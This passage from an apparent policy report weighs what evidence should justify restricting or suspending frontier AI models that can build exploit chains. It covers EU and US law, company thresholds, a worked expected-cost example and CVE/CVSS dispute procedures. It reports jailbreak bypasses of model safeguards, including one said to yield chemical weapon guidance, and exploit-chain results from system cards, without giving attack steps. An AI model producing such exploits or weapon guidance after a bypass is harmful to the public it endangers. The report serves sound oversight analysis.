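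That comparison of the bypasses is right, but the two decisions could still be consistent if officials thought GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the new models, was much less dangerous than Mythos 5 without its safeguards, since a broad bypass of a weaker model may matter less than a narrow bypass of a stronger one. Without a published standard, nobody outside the government can tell whether officials reasoned this way.

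### European and state law

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets out its steps more clearly. A panel of independent scientists can send the European Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses "a concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The AI Office can then evaluate the model, and can demand access to it through an API or even access to its source code. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce it. The Act's recitals list helping to discover and exploit vulnerabilities as one source of systemic risk.

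The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act requires a "serious and substantiated concern" before the Commission can ask a developer to reduce risk, but requires only that a recall be "necessary and appropriate". This leaves the most drastic power with the vaguest standard, although the Commission would find it hard to defend a recall on weaker evidence than it needs to request a fix. Under the text adopted in 2024, these powers apply from 2 August 2026, seven weeks after the Fable 5 order.

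American state laws deal mainly with reporting and audits. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. It defines such incidents mostly by harm that has already happened or by a loss of control over the model, so a vulnerability chain that has only run in a laboratory would usually not count. The state can seek fines for violations, but the law doesn't create a power to suspend a model, so it has no evidence standard for doing so.

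Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law for developers that earn more than $500 million a year. *Policy Pulse* reports that they will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also pay for an independent safety audit every year. These audits could give an authority a record of a model's abilities before any dispute begins, but the law doesn't take effect until January 2028.

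### Company thresholds

The large developers have their own thresholds, some of which mention chains. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares members' policies as of January. Anthropic and Microsoft both give the discovery of "novel zero-day exploit chains" as an example of a dangerous capability. Meta's threshold is unusual in considering time, since it depends on whether a model can find and reliably exploit critical flaws before defenders can patch them. The forum found that a single test is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that nobody yet knows which combination of tests would. Several members refer to "significant" help for attackers without defining the word.

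OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two cyber thresholds. A model is "High" if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It is "Critical" if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity and write working exploits for them in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

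OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three GPT-5.6 models as High. To test for Critical, OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol search widely used, hardened software for several days at a time. Crashes counted only as leads, and the model had to produce evidence that a separate checking system could confirm. Sol found credible memory flaws and turned some into exploit primitives, but it never produced a complete working chain. Its main weakness was judging which leads deserved more work.

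A month later, OpenAI announced that its researchers had used a specialised version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to find two flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. An attacker could chain them to corrupt memory and escape the browser's sandbox, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). This is consistent with the High rating, because the Critical threshold requires the model to work without people. But that difference matters much less if the only question is whether the model could help an attacker build a chain.

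OpenAI used two standards of evidence for its next model, GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that the model was Critical. On that basis, it paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model's actions everywhere the model ran as an agent. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI announced that it believed the model met the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later with stronger safeguards, and at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a group of testers.

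OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains the evidence for the second decision. Experts gave the model a goal, source code and standard tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. In 29 hours, it built a chain that escaped a browser's sandbox and ran code on the computer. The experts later found that the browser build lacked some of the real product's protections, so they asked the model to adapt the chain to the official stable release. This took another 12 hours and moved the result up the ladder of evidence, from a full run under relaxed conditions to a full run on a default installation.

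The model also took over a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours. OpenAI said in its 1 September announcement that the model had combined several flaws into a chain, but wrote in the system card that the model had used only one of several flaws. The damage is the same either way, but an authority would need to ask OpenAI which description is right before relying on the result as evidence of chaining.

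Other results are harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploit writing, but OpenAI suspects that some of the flaws were in the model's training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. In separate tests by Irregular, Astra succeeded on 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. None of Astra's successes were on fully hardened targets.

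One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" hardened systems. OpenAI seems to have chosen the more cautious reading, and AISI's December range test later supported the rating. The August decision was even more cautious, since OpenAI acted before it had made up its mind. A company can use a low standard of evidence to restrict its own unreleased model, because few outsiders lose anything if the decision is wrong. A government needs better evidence to cut off a product with millions of users, or else it needs to limit the order to a shorter period.

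### A ladder of responses

CNAS recommends that the government match its response to the severity of a bypass. The options escalate from patching the bypass, to correcting the safeguards more broadly, to limiting access to people whose identity the developer has verified, to cutting off public access. Officials can also protect the likely targets instead of restricting the model. CNAS doesn't specify which findings justify which response, but its axes can be combined with the evidence about the chain to create a provisional scale of responses.

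| Response | Chain or bypass | Severity | Capability gain | Breadth | Active use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the developer and affected software makers | A specific report that someone can test | Any | Unknown | Unknown | None needed |
| Faster patching | Testers have reproduced the flaws | High, or lower if a flaw completes a severe chain | Irrelevant | Many exposed systems | None needed, but it shortens the deadline |
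| Safeguard fix | Testers have reproduced the bypass | The output would help a real attack | Above zero | One technique is enough | None needed |
| Verified access | The chain has run on a default installation | Full control of important systems | Large compared with what attackers have today | The model can do this on many targets | None needed |
| Suspension | Outsiders have reproduced the chain and the bypass | Severe harm to many organisations | Large, with no close substitute | The bypass works on long tasks and many targets | Attackers are using the model this way, or could before a fix is ready |

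An authority shouldn't average the columns. If the capability gain is zero, neither verified access nor suspension would achieve much, however severe the chain is. If nobody can get past the safeguards, a dangerous model may need only continued testing. The authority also needn't work through the rows in order, and can ask for a patch and a safeguard fix on the same day.

If there is evidence that attackers are exploiting a flaw a model found, but with their own tools, faster patching will help and suspending the model will not. US agencies already face deadlines as short as three days for some exploited flaws (*Policy Pulse*, September 2026). If attackers are using the model itself, the developer can close their accounts and block the method. Suspension makes sense when the developer can't do that quickly enough.

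On the public evidence, Amazon's report on Fable 5 justified a notice and a safeguard fix. It didn't describe a working chain, and weaker models could apparently do the same work. GPT-5.6 Sol is a harder case because AISI's bypasses were broad and worked on long tasks, while OpenAI's tests had found no complete chain. Those findings support an urgent fix and verified access to the most sensitive functions. For GPT-6 Astra, the browser chain on a stable release supports verified access, which OpenAI chose for advanced cyber work.

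OpenAI runs a verified-access programme called Daybreak Blue, and Google has a similar one called Fairwind. *Policy Pulse* reports that neither company has published its criteria and argues that such lists exclude independent researchers, small teams and volunteer maintainers. These people maintain much of the software that attackers would target. An authority that asks for verified access should therefore ask for published criteria and a quick decision on each application. The Federation of American Scientists makes a similar request about the government's own trusted partners.

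### A worked decision

How sure an authority has to be before it acts depends on how large a loss each kind of mistake would cause. The ladder doesn't set this threshold. Suppose someone reports that a public model can be made to produce a chain that would damage hospitals. Suspending the model would cause a loss of 100 units, including the harm to defenders who rely on it. If the report is true, suspension would prevent a loss of 2,000. The authority should suspend the model if the probability that the report is true, multiplied by 2,000, is greater than 100, which means any probability above 5%.

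Suppose officials initially give a report a 10% chance of being true, because most such reports turn out to be exaggerated. On those figures, they should suspend the model at once. But suppose they can also have a laboratory repeat the work, with a test that confirms 90% of true reports (its sensitivity) and rejects 90% of false ones (its specificity). Of 1,000 similar reports, 100 would be true and 900 false.

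| | True reports | False reports | Probability that the report is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test confirms the report | 90 | 90 | 90 of 180, or 50% |
| The test rejects the report | 10 | 810 | 10 of 820, or 1.2% |

A rejection lowers the probability from 10% to 1.2%, well below the 5% needed to justify suspension. One short test therefore has an 82% chance of reversing the decision.

The calculation can also include timing. Suppose the suspension must last 20 days so software makers can patch, at a cost of 5 a day. The test takes two days. If the report is true and the model stays available, the loss of 2,000 accumulates evenly over the 20 days. The authority has four main options.

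| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 200 |
| Suspend for 20 days without testing | 100 |
| Test while the model stays available, then suspend if the test confirms the report | 54 |
| Suspend for two days while testing, then continue only if the test confirms the report | 44 |

The last figure has three parts. The two-day suspension adds 10. There is an 18% chance that the test confirms the report and the suspension continues for the remaining 18 days, a further loss of 90, which adds about 16. There is also a 1% chance that the test rejects a true report and the model returns too early, causing a loss of 1,800, which adds 18.

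Most of the benefit comes from ending the suspension when the test fails to confirm the report. An order without an expiry date can easily become the second option, because officials have less reason to hurry the test once the model is suspended. If the order expires after a few days unless they confirm the report, officials as well as the developer have a reason to want the test done quickly. Similarly, American judges must normally limit a temporary restraining order to 14 days if they issue it without hearing the other side.

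The expiry date should allow enough time for a fair test. A laboratory may fail to reproduce a bypass because its staff lack the skill or the exact prompts. If the test confirmed only 60% of true reports, a rejection would leave the probability at 4.7%, barely below the threshold. Officials might then reasonably extend the order for a second test by a different team. They shouldn't treat the two tests as independent if both teams use the same written instructions and software, because an error in either could mislead both teams.

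The 5% threshold also depends on how much of the loss a suspension would prevent. If attackers could get 90% of the same help elsewhere, suspending the model would prevent a loss of about 200 instead of 2,000, and the threshold would rise to 50%. If they could get all of it elsewhere, no probability would justify suspension. This is why Anthropic's comparison with weaker models mattered so much in June, even if every claim in Amazon's report was true.

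The inputs are guesses, and two honest officials could easily disagree about them by a factor of five. If the preventable loss were 400, the threshold would be 25%, and the same 10% report would no longer justify a suspension. Writing the numbers down is still useful because the developer can then challenge the estimate of the loss, and the authority can challenge the developer's estimate of the cost.

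### Acting early and waiting for proof

The strongest reason to act early is that the damage may be irreversible. Attackers began using the BeyondTrust flaw within four days of its disclosure, so a full investigation could finish after the attack it was meant to prevent. The developer also controls much of the evidence, including the logs and the version of the model without safeguards. If an authority had to prove its case before acting, the developer could delay action by cooperating slowly.

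Even the right threshold, if it is low, also produces many mistakes. In the example, an authority that suspended a model on every report with a 10% chance of being right would be wrong nine times in ten. Those suspensions are still justified under the calculation because the one correct suspension prevents such a large loss. But the other nine harm developers and users who did nothing wrong, and companies that expect sudden shutdowns may become less willing to share bad news with the government.

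Acting on a narrow finding could also stop every release. AISI found a universal bypass for GPT-5.5 within six hours, and later found bypasses for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. CNAS attributes this to a general weakness of machine learning, since a model learns only an approximate boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse. Testers reported in January 2026 that they had made 198,000 attempts on one of Anthropic's defences without finding a universal bypass, though they did find narrow ones. If a narrow bypass were enough for suspension, even the best-defended model would qualify, and an authority would have to suspend every model or choose which developers to punish.

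Suspension also takes tools away from defenders. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks, which gives defenders a chance to repair software first. OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion because it sells the model, but its test results support it for GPT-5.6 Sol, which found serious flaws and couldn't complete a chain. The argument is weaker for GPT-6 Astra, which could complete one. As models improve at exploitation, the case could grow stronger for restricting general access while keeping it open to people who maintain important software.

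Both concerns are easier to meet if the authority decides how quickly to act separately from how severely to act. On weak evidence, it can send a notice, request the logs and start a test within hours. If the possible loss is very large, it can also suspend the model for a few days. It should require stronger evidence for longer restrictions, because it has more time to check.

### Why a CVSS score alone is a poor trigger

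A simpler rule, such as restricting any model that produces a chain scoring 9.0 or more, would miss some of the most worrying results, although it would be public and easy to apply. GPT-6 Astra's takeover of a hardened operating system would score about 7.8 under CVSS version 3.1 because it began from an ordinary user's account. The result would not trigger the rule, even though OpenAI treated it as part of the evidence for its highest rating.

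The rule would also restrict models that pose little extra danger. A cheap, old model that found Log4Shell would trigger it, because that flaw has the maximum score of 10. Models used for defence would trigger it most often, because their users routinely ask them to look for severe flaws. Developers could avoid restrictions by searching less or reporting fewer flaws, which would leave the software less safe.

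CVSS is more useful for deciding how fast to patch, because the score describes the software that needs the patch. In a decision about a model, the score can help estimate the loss, alongside the number of exposed systems and what they do. It doesn't measure the probability that the report is true or the share of the loss that a suspension would prevent. In the worked example, changing either of those reversed the decision, even though the severity of the chain stayed the same.

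## Settling a dispute between developer and authority

A developer may still disagree with an authority's conclusion when the authority has applied a careful standard of evidence. In June 2026, Anthropic and the Commerce Department argued for 18 days, then settled without agreeing on how severe the bypass was. Software makers and vulnerability databases have had smaller disputes of this kind for years. Their procedures for handling them are uneven, but they give some idea of what a third party can settle.

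### What the two sides disagree about

A dispute over a chain usually contains several disagreements, and they need different treatment.

| What the sides contest | How to settle it |
|---|---|
| Whether the chain works | Outsiders run it on a default installation, using only the written report |
| How severe it is | Two assessors watch the same run, choose CVSS values separately, and compare them metric by metric |
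| What the model added | Testers give other models the same task, information, budget and number of attempts |
| What response is proportionate | No test can settle this, so the authority decides and gives its reasons |

Scoring severity still takes some judgement after testing. A test run shows whether the attacker needed an account or a user's click, but not how to read FIRST's sentence about "least restrictive" values. The developer and the authority can agree on a reading before either knows which score it will produce.

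Proportionality is different because the sides can agree on every fact and still disagree about what to do. Suppose both accept that the chain works, scores 8.8, and succeeds a tenth as often with the best alternative model. The authority may want to suspend the model because it fears an attack on hospitals. The developer may oppose suspension because hospitals use the model to find flaws in their own systems. Choosing between those harms is a policy decision, and officials are accountable for it in a way that a testing laboratory isn't.

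People often treat these disagreements as one. When officials called the Fable 5 bypass a "cyber weapon", the phrase implied high severity, a large capability gain and a need for drastic action, and Anthropic had to answer all three claims at once.

### Disputing a CVE record

The CVE Program's current rules, in force since 25 August 2026, allow anyone to dispute a decision about whether something is a vulnerability, or the content of a published record. A policy from the CVE Program (2022) set out the original steps. The person disputing the record sends written reasons to the organisation that issued the CVE, which has three business days to acknowledge them and five more to decide. Anyone who disagrees with the result can appeal to a Root, an organisation that supervises a group of issuers, and then to a top-level Root such as MITRE. A council of Roots can then take the case, and its decision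 is final.

If a dispute has merit but the issuer won't change the record, the record gets a "disputed" tag. The current rules require an explanation with the tag, and members of the CVE Program must show both wherever they display the record. The program revised its dispute policy in July 2025 because many people had found the process complex and like a "black box", according to its *CVE Announce* (2025).

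Disputes are rare. In runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), Tod Beardsley, a member of the CVE Board, counted 120 records marked as disputed among about 40,000 CVEs labelled 2025. Issuers had withdrawn another 18 after a dispute. Beardsley suggests that most records may be sound, or that the dispute process may be so tiresome that few people bother, and the counts are consistent with both explanations.

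Some disputed records stay disputed permanently. Minutes of the CVE Board (2025) record the view that a group with varied perspectives should make a final decision, and the opposing view that readers are better off seeing both sides and deciding for themselves. Showing both sides works well enough for a single flaw, because each company can decide whether to patch. But a model is either available to the public or not, so someone has to make the final decision, though they can still publish the dissent.

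The curl project went through a full dispute in 2026. It issued CVEs for its own software, so it judged reports about its own code. Stenberg's *a CVE dispute* describes a bug that could make curl accept the wrong security certificate if a web address began with a dot. Such addresses are illegal in the internet's naming system, so an attacker would usually need local access to make one work. The project fixed the bug in December 2025 but refused to issue a CVE, and the person who reported it appealed.

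The appeal reached curl on 10 February. MITRE asked for curl's reasons again in May and in June, and got much the same answer each time. On 24 June, after 134 days, it agreed with curl. The decision looks right, because the attack needs so many unlikely conditions. But MITRE's letter mostly repeats curl's reasoning, so outsiders can't tell how closely it examined the bug. Software makers don't always win these disputes. In another case discussed by the CVE Board, a software maker disagreed with an organisation that had reported a flaw on a researcher's behalf, and the organisation published the record itself.

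### The 9.8 rating for a curl bug

Three years earlier, curl had been on the other side of such a dispute. In August 2023, Stenberg learned that an old curl bug was listed as CVE-2020-19909 and that the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) had scored it 9.8. If a user set an extremely long delay before retrying a transfer, the number overflowed and curl could retry much too soon. Stenberg considered this a silly bug with no effect on security.

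He asked MITRE to withdraw the CVE and the NVD to correct the score, and described the results in *Bogus CVE follow-ups* (2023). MITRE refused, arguing that frequent retries could overload a service. The NVD replied within days that the record had contained very little information, and that its policy in such cases is to assume the worst. It then proposed new values for five of the eight metrics.

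| Metric | First rating | Revised rating |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Network | Local |
| Privileges Required | None | Low |
| Confidentiality | High | None |
| Integrity | High | None |
| Availability | High | Low |
| Score | 9.8 Critical | 3.3 Low |

Stenberg still thought the bug deserved no score, but the correction removed most of the harm. The correction was possible because the NVD had published its vector, so anyone could see which assumptions were wrong. It was less reassuring that the NVD cited Reddit discussions when making the correction, since as far as Stenberg knew, none of curl's core contributors had taken part in them.

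Assuming the worst gives whoever has the missing information a reason to supply it. But a 9.8 based on assumptions looks the same as a 9.8 based on a working exploit, so officials who score a chain before testing it should mark each value they have assumed.

### How NIST compares its scores with other people's

NIST, which runs the NVD, compares its own CVSS values with those of organisations that issue CVEs. It checks all eight version 3.1 metrics for an issuer's 40 most recent eligible CVEs, 320 values in total, and publishes the percentage that match. Many readers would mistake this for the percentage of scores that match, which can be far lower.

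In NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc* (2026), NIST and GitHub chose the same value for 262 of 320 metrics (81.9%), but they agreed on every metric for only three of the 40 CVEs. In NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Talos* (2026), which covers Cisco's security research group, 84.7% of the values match, but none of the 40 vectors match in full.

Disagreement on a single metric can change a flaw's severity band. For CVE-2026-43994, GitHub and NIST agreed on seven metrics, but GitHub rated the attack's complexity High and NIST rated it Low. As a result, GitHub's vector scores 8.1 and NIST's scores 9.8, which fall in different bands.

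These samples may exaggerate how often the organisations disagree. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) notes, from interviews with NVD analysts, that people may take the absence of a separate NIST score as agreement. CVEs with two scores could therefore over-represent disagreement. In the paper's sample of 44,180 CVEs with both scores, the median CVE differed from NIST's version on at least one metric for 194 of 266 issuers. Counting missing NIST scores as agreement lowered the figure to 139 of 288, so disagreement was common either way.

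NIST gives a short reason for each mismatch, and many of the mismatches repeat the same disagreement. In the Talos comparison, 18 of the 49 mismatches arose because Talos rated the loss of availability Low and NIST found nothing in the public information to indicate that the loss was limited. Another 13 concerned whether an attacker described as a "user" needs an account. Settling those two points would remove 31 of the 49 mismatches. In the GitHub comparison, 19 of 58 mismatches were about attack complexity, and NIST explained each time that its analyst had found no sign of the obstacles that would justify a High rating.

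Many of NIST's reasons amount to a lack of public information. In a dispute over a chain, both sides could work from the same confidential report, so most disagreements of that kind should disappear, though others would remain. Zhang and colleagues took examples to NIST and six issuers and sorted the causes into eight groups. Some were human errors, but in some cases the two organisations were right to choose different values. A referee should therefore ask for a reason for each contested metric and shouldn't assume that one side has made a mistake.

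### The review of Anthropic's cryptography results

In November 2026, outside experts took two weeks to assess a much more difficult AI finding. An unreleased Anthropic model had found a new way for a quantum computer to attack certain problems involving lattices (high-dimensional grids of points). Two US encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on such problems being hard to protect data from future quantum computers.

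Anthropic sent the results to several cryptographers on 16 November. Their group, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on 30 November, the day the results became public. CIRG was new and had 21 members, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

CIRG found that, at the key lengths people use, the attack needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks on the two standards, which were already far from feasible. The new method matters because the computation it needs grows more slowly as keys get longer. The group expected someone to improve the method soon and left open whether that would make the standards easier to break. It recommended continuing the move to quantum-resistant encryption and choosing the highest security level each application can support.

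A day later, Ryan (2026) separately reviewed the results and reached the same main conclusion, that they don't break lattice-based cryptography, in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, a post for the security company Trail of Bits. On 3 December, NIST announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

This is a good model for three reasons. The experts compared the new attack with existing attacks, as an assessor does when measuring capability gain. They separated what they knew from what they expected. They gave advice, but NIST, which was responsible for the standards, made the decision.

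It was also an easy case, because the developer and the reviewers didn't disagree. Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of lattice the standards use. Anthropic also chose whom to tell first, which a government would probably not accept in a dispute. A mathematical proof is also easy to share, whereas reviewers of a bypass need access to the developer's model, and reviewers of a chain need a copy of the software it attacks.

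### Going to court

Courts can do little to check the evidence behind a US export control order. Judges normally review agency decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act and can overturn one that is "arbitrary and capricious", but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export control decisions from that kind of review. A judge would therefore probably never consider whether Amazon's report supported the order against Fable 5.

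The developer can also make the narrower argument that officials exceeded the powers Congress gave them. The Chinese textile company Changji Esquel tried this after the Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist over alleged forced labour. In 2022, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to block the listing while the case continued. A company making this argument has to show that officials broke a clear and mandatory limit in the law, which is hard when the rules require only "an unacceptable risk".

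The developer can also bring a constitutional claim. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the same court considered a presidential order that forced a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farms near a US Navy site. It held that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it, even though the law barred courts from reviewing the president's decision itself. An AI developer could cite this case to demand the evidence about a bypass. The argument might still fail, because courts have been reluctant to recognise a right to export, and officials can classify the most important evidence.

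The Commerce Department also hears appeals itself. An affected company has 45 days to appeal to the under secretary in charge of the export control bureau, whose decision is final. In June, the company would have had to ask Jeffrey Kessler to overrule his superior, Howard Lutnick. The order normally stays in force during the appeal.

The EU AI Act gives developers stronger procedural rights, mostly by applying an existing EU regulation on product inspections. The authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond before taking it. In urgent cases it can act first, but must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

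The Act also allows the AI Office to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requesting a restriction. If the developer offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. The Commission can appoint independent experts, including members of the Act's scientific panel, to evaluate the model.

A developer usually has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a binding Commission decision. The decision stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The Act calls a restriction a "request", which leaves some doubt about whether a developer could challenge it directly. But the Commission can fine a developer that refuses, so there is a strong case for treating the request as binding.

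EU judges can ask whether the evidence supports a decision, but they usually give the Commission wide latitude on complex technical questions. US and EU courts are therefore both more likely to decide whether the developer had a fair hearing than whether a chain deserved a severity score of 9.8.

### Complaints about developers as judges

Disputes also arise when an outside researcher reports a bypass and the developer disagrees about its severity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, complain that developers "listen, but contest severity", decide alone when to fix a problem, and often grade reports by unpublished criteria. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to grade reports as less severe. Barton-Cooper sent SpaceX's AI division a bypass in October 2025, with evidence that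 the model would give step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

A developer can contest a severity rating in good faith. Researchers can earn money and a reputation from serious findings, so they have a reason to rate severity high. Anthropic contested the severity of Amazon's report and, on the public evidence, was probably right. A more convincing complaint is that no independent party checks the developer's answer.

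Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their criteria and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with approval from its leadership, and would have to include the case in published statistics. In the longer term, they propose a clearinghouse that would grade bypasses for the whole industry, notify every affected developer and the government at the same time, and allow the researcher to publish after a limited delay. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. The authors therefore know the problem well, but FAR.AI might also get work from their proposals.

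CNAS proposes a government version, in which CAISI and the NSA would run a standing process to reproduce and rate bypasses and decide when it is safe to publish them. They would also meet developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. CNAS says this process "would not make decisions for the government" and would only supply a reliable account of the threat.

A standing process would have helped in June, when officials had about a day to assess Amazon's report. But CAISI can't be neutral when a developer disputes a Commerce Department decision, because it is part of that department, which issued the order against Fable 5.

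### A procedure for a contested restriction

The successful parts of these examples could form a workable procedure for cases where an authority has restricted, or is about to restrict, a model that people already use and the developer disagrees. The 14-day limit matches both the time CIRG took and the usual limit on an American temporary restraining order.

| By the end of | What happens |
|---|---|
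| Day 1 | The authority gives the developer the report, the exact prompts and its reasons. The developer gives the testers its logs and access to the model, with and without safeguards |
| Day 2 | Each side lists the claims it accepts and the claims it disputes |
| Day 3 | The two sides agree on a test plan. If they can't, the testers choose one and record the objections |
| Day 9 | The testers repeat the bypass and the chain, and run the same task on other models |
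| Day 11 | The testers deliver a written finding on severity and capability gain, including any dissents |
| Day 12 | Each side responds in writing |
| Day 14 | The restriction ends unless the authority renews it and explains why |

The testers should work for a body that neither side controls, such as a federally funded research centre. A panel of three could supervise them. Each side would choose one member and those two would choose the chair, as commercial arbitrators often do. The written finding should give a reason for each CVSS value, as NIST does. It should also report success rates for the model and its alternatives separately.

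The test plan is the step most likely to decide the outcome. If a weaker model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%. If it fails all 60 attempts, that limit falls to about 5%. The Decoder reported a cost of $85 per run for Claude Opus. At that price, 60 attempts on each of five models would cost about $25,500, which is very little compared with the cost of suspending a major product.

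The plan should also prevent either side from winning just by putting more effort into testing. Given equal budgets, an expert chosen by the developer could try to get the best results from the weaker models, while one chosen by the authority does the same with the disputed model. Both sides should agree beforehand on what counts as a small gain. For example, the gain could be small if a freely available model succeeds at least half as often as the disputed model at a similar cost.

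A developer could stall by withholding logs, and officials could do the same by withholding prompts. The NVD's practice of assuming the worst suggests a remedy. If one side withholds something the testers need, the testers should assume the missing material would have supported the other side, and say so in the finding.

If the panel can't agree, the authority still has to decide. Its order and any public statement should then describe the severity as disputed and summarise the dissent, as a CVE record would. Each renewal should last at most another 14 days and be based on the latest evidence, so that a temporary order doesn't become permanent by default.

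### Where the procedure could fail

Secrecy is the hardest problem. On 6 December, CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat to the public'* (2026) reported a joint statement about cryptographic weaknesses that the companies' unreleased models had found. The companies also recommended a faster move to quantum-resistant encryption. Because they haven't published the research, the public can't check their claim that it presents no immediate threat the way cryptographers checked the lattice results.

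The testers could write a public finding and a confidential one for a chain. The public version would give the vector, the success rates and the comparison with other models, none of which reveals how to carry out the attack. The confidential version would contain the working chain. If officials classify part of the evidence, the developer should be able to name employees with security clearances to read and answer it.

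The comparison with other models could leak the chain, because sending the task to a rival's online service puts details of an unpatched flaw on that company's servers. To avoid this, testers can run open-weight models on their own machines, ask rivals for isolated copies of closed models, or build a similar task around planted flaws. A planted task is the safest, but the losing side can argue that the real chain was harder or easier.

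Fourteen days is also too long to leave a serious threat alone, since attackers were exploiting the BeyondTrust flaw within four days. The authority may need to keep a restriction in place during the tests, and software makers shouldn't wait for the finding to start on a patch. Simple disputes could end much sooner. If the only question is whether three other models can find the same flaws, testers might answer it in a day. In Europe, developers normally get ten working days to respond, which would take up the whole two weeks, so the Commission would have to run the tests during that period or rely on the exception for urgent cases.

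Few qualified testers are free of conflicts of interest. The NSA uses software flaws to gather intelligence, so it may want some chains to stay secret. AISI is outside the US government but relies on good relations with developers for early access to their models. Private security companies want contracts from both developers and the government. Panel members could disclose these ties, and each side could reject a fixed number of candidates. Developers and the government could also pay into a shared fund before any dispute begins, so that a tester's fee doesn't depend on who wins.

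There may not be enough reviewers either. NIST no longer scores every CVE because there are too many, and the people who can judge a browser chain often work for an AI developer, a browser maker or an intelligence agency. If each dispute took five people ten working days, ten disputes a year would take 500 working days, or slightly more than two people's full-time work. That is manageable for restrictions on public models but not for every reported bypass. Security clearances can take months, so the authority would need to choose and vet its reviewers before a dispute arose.
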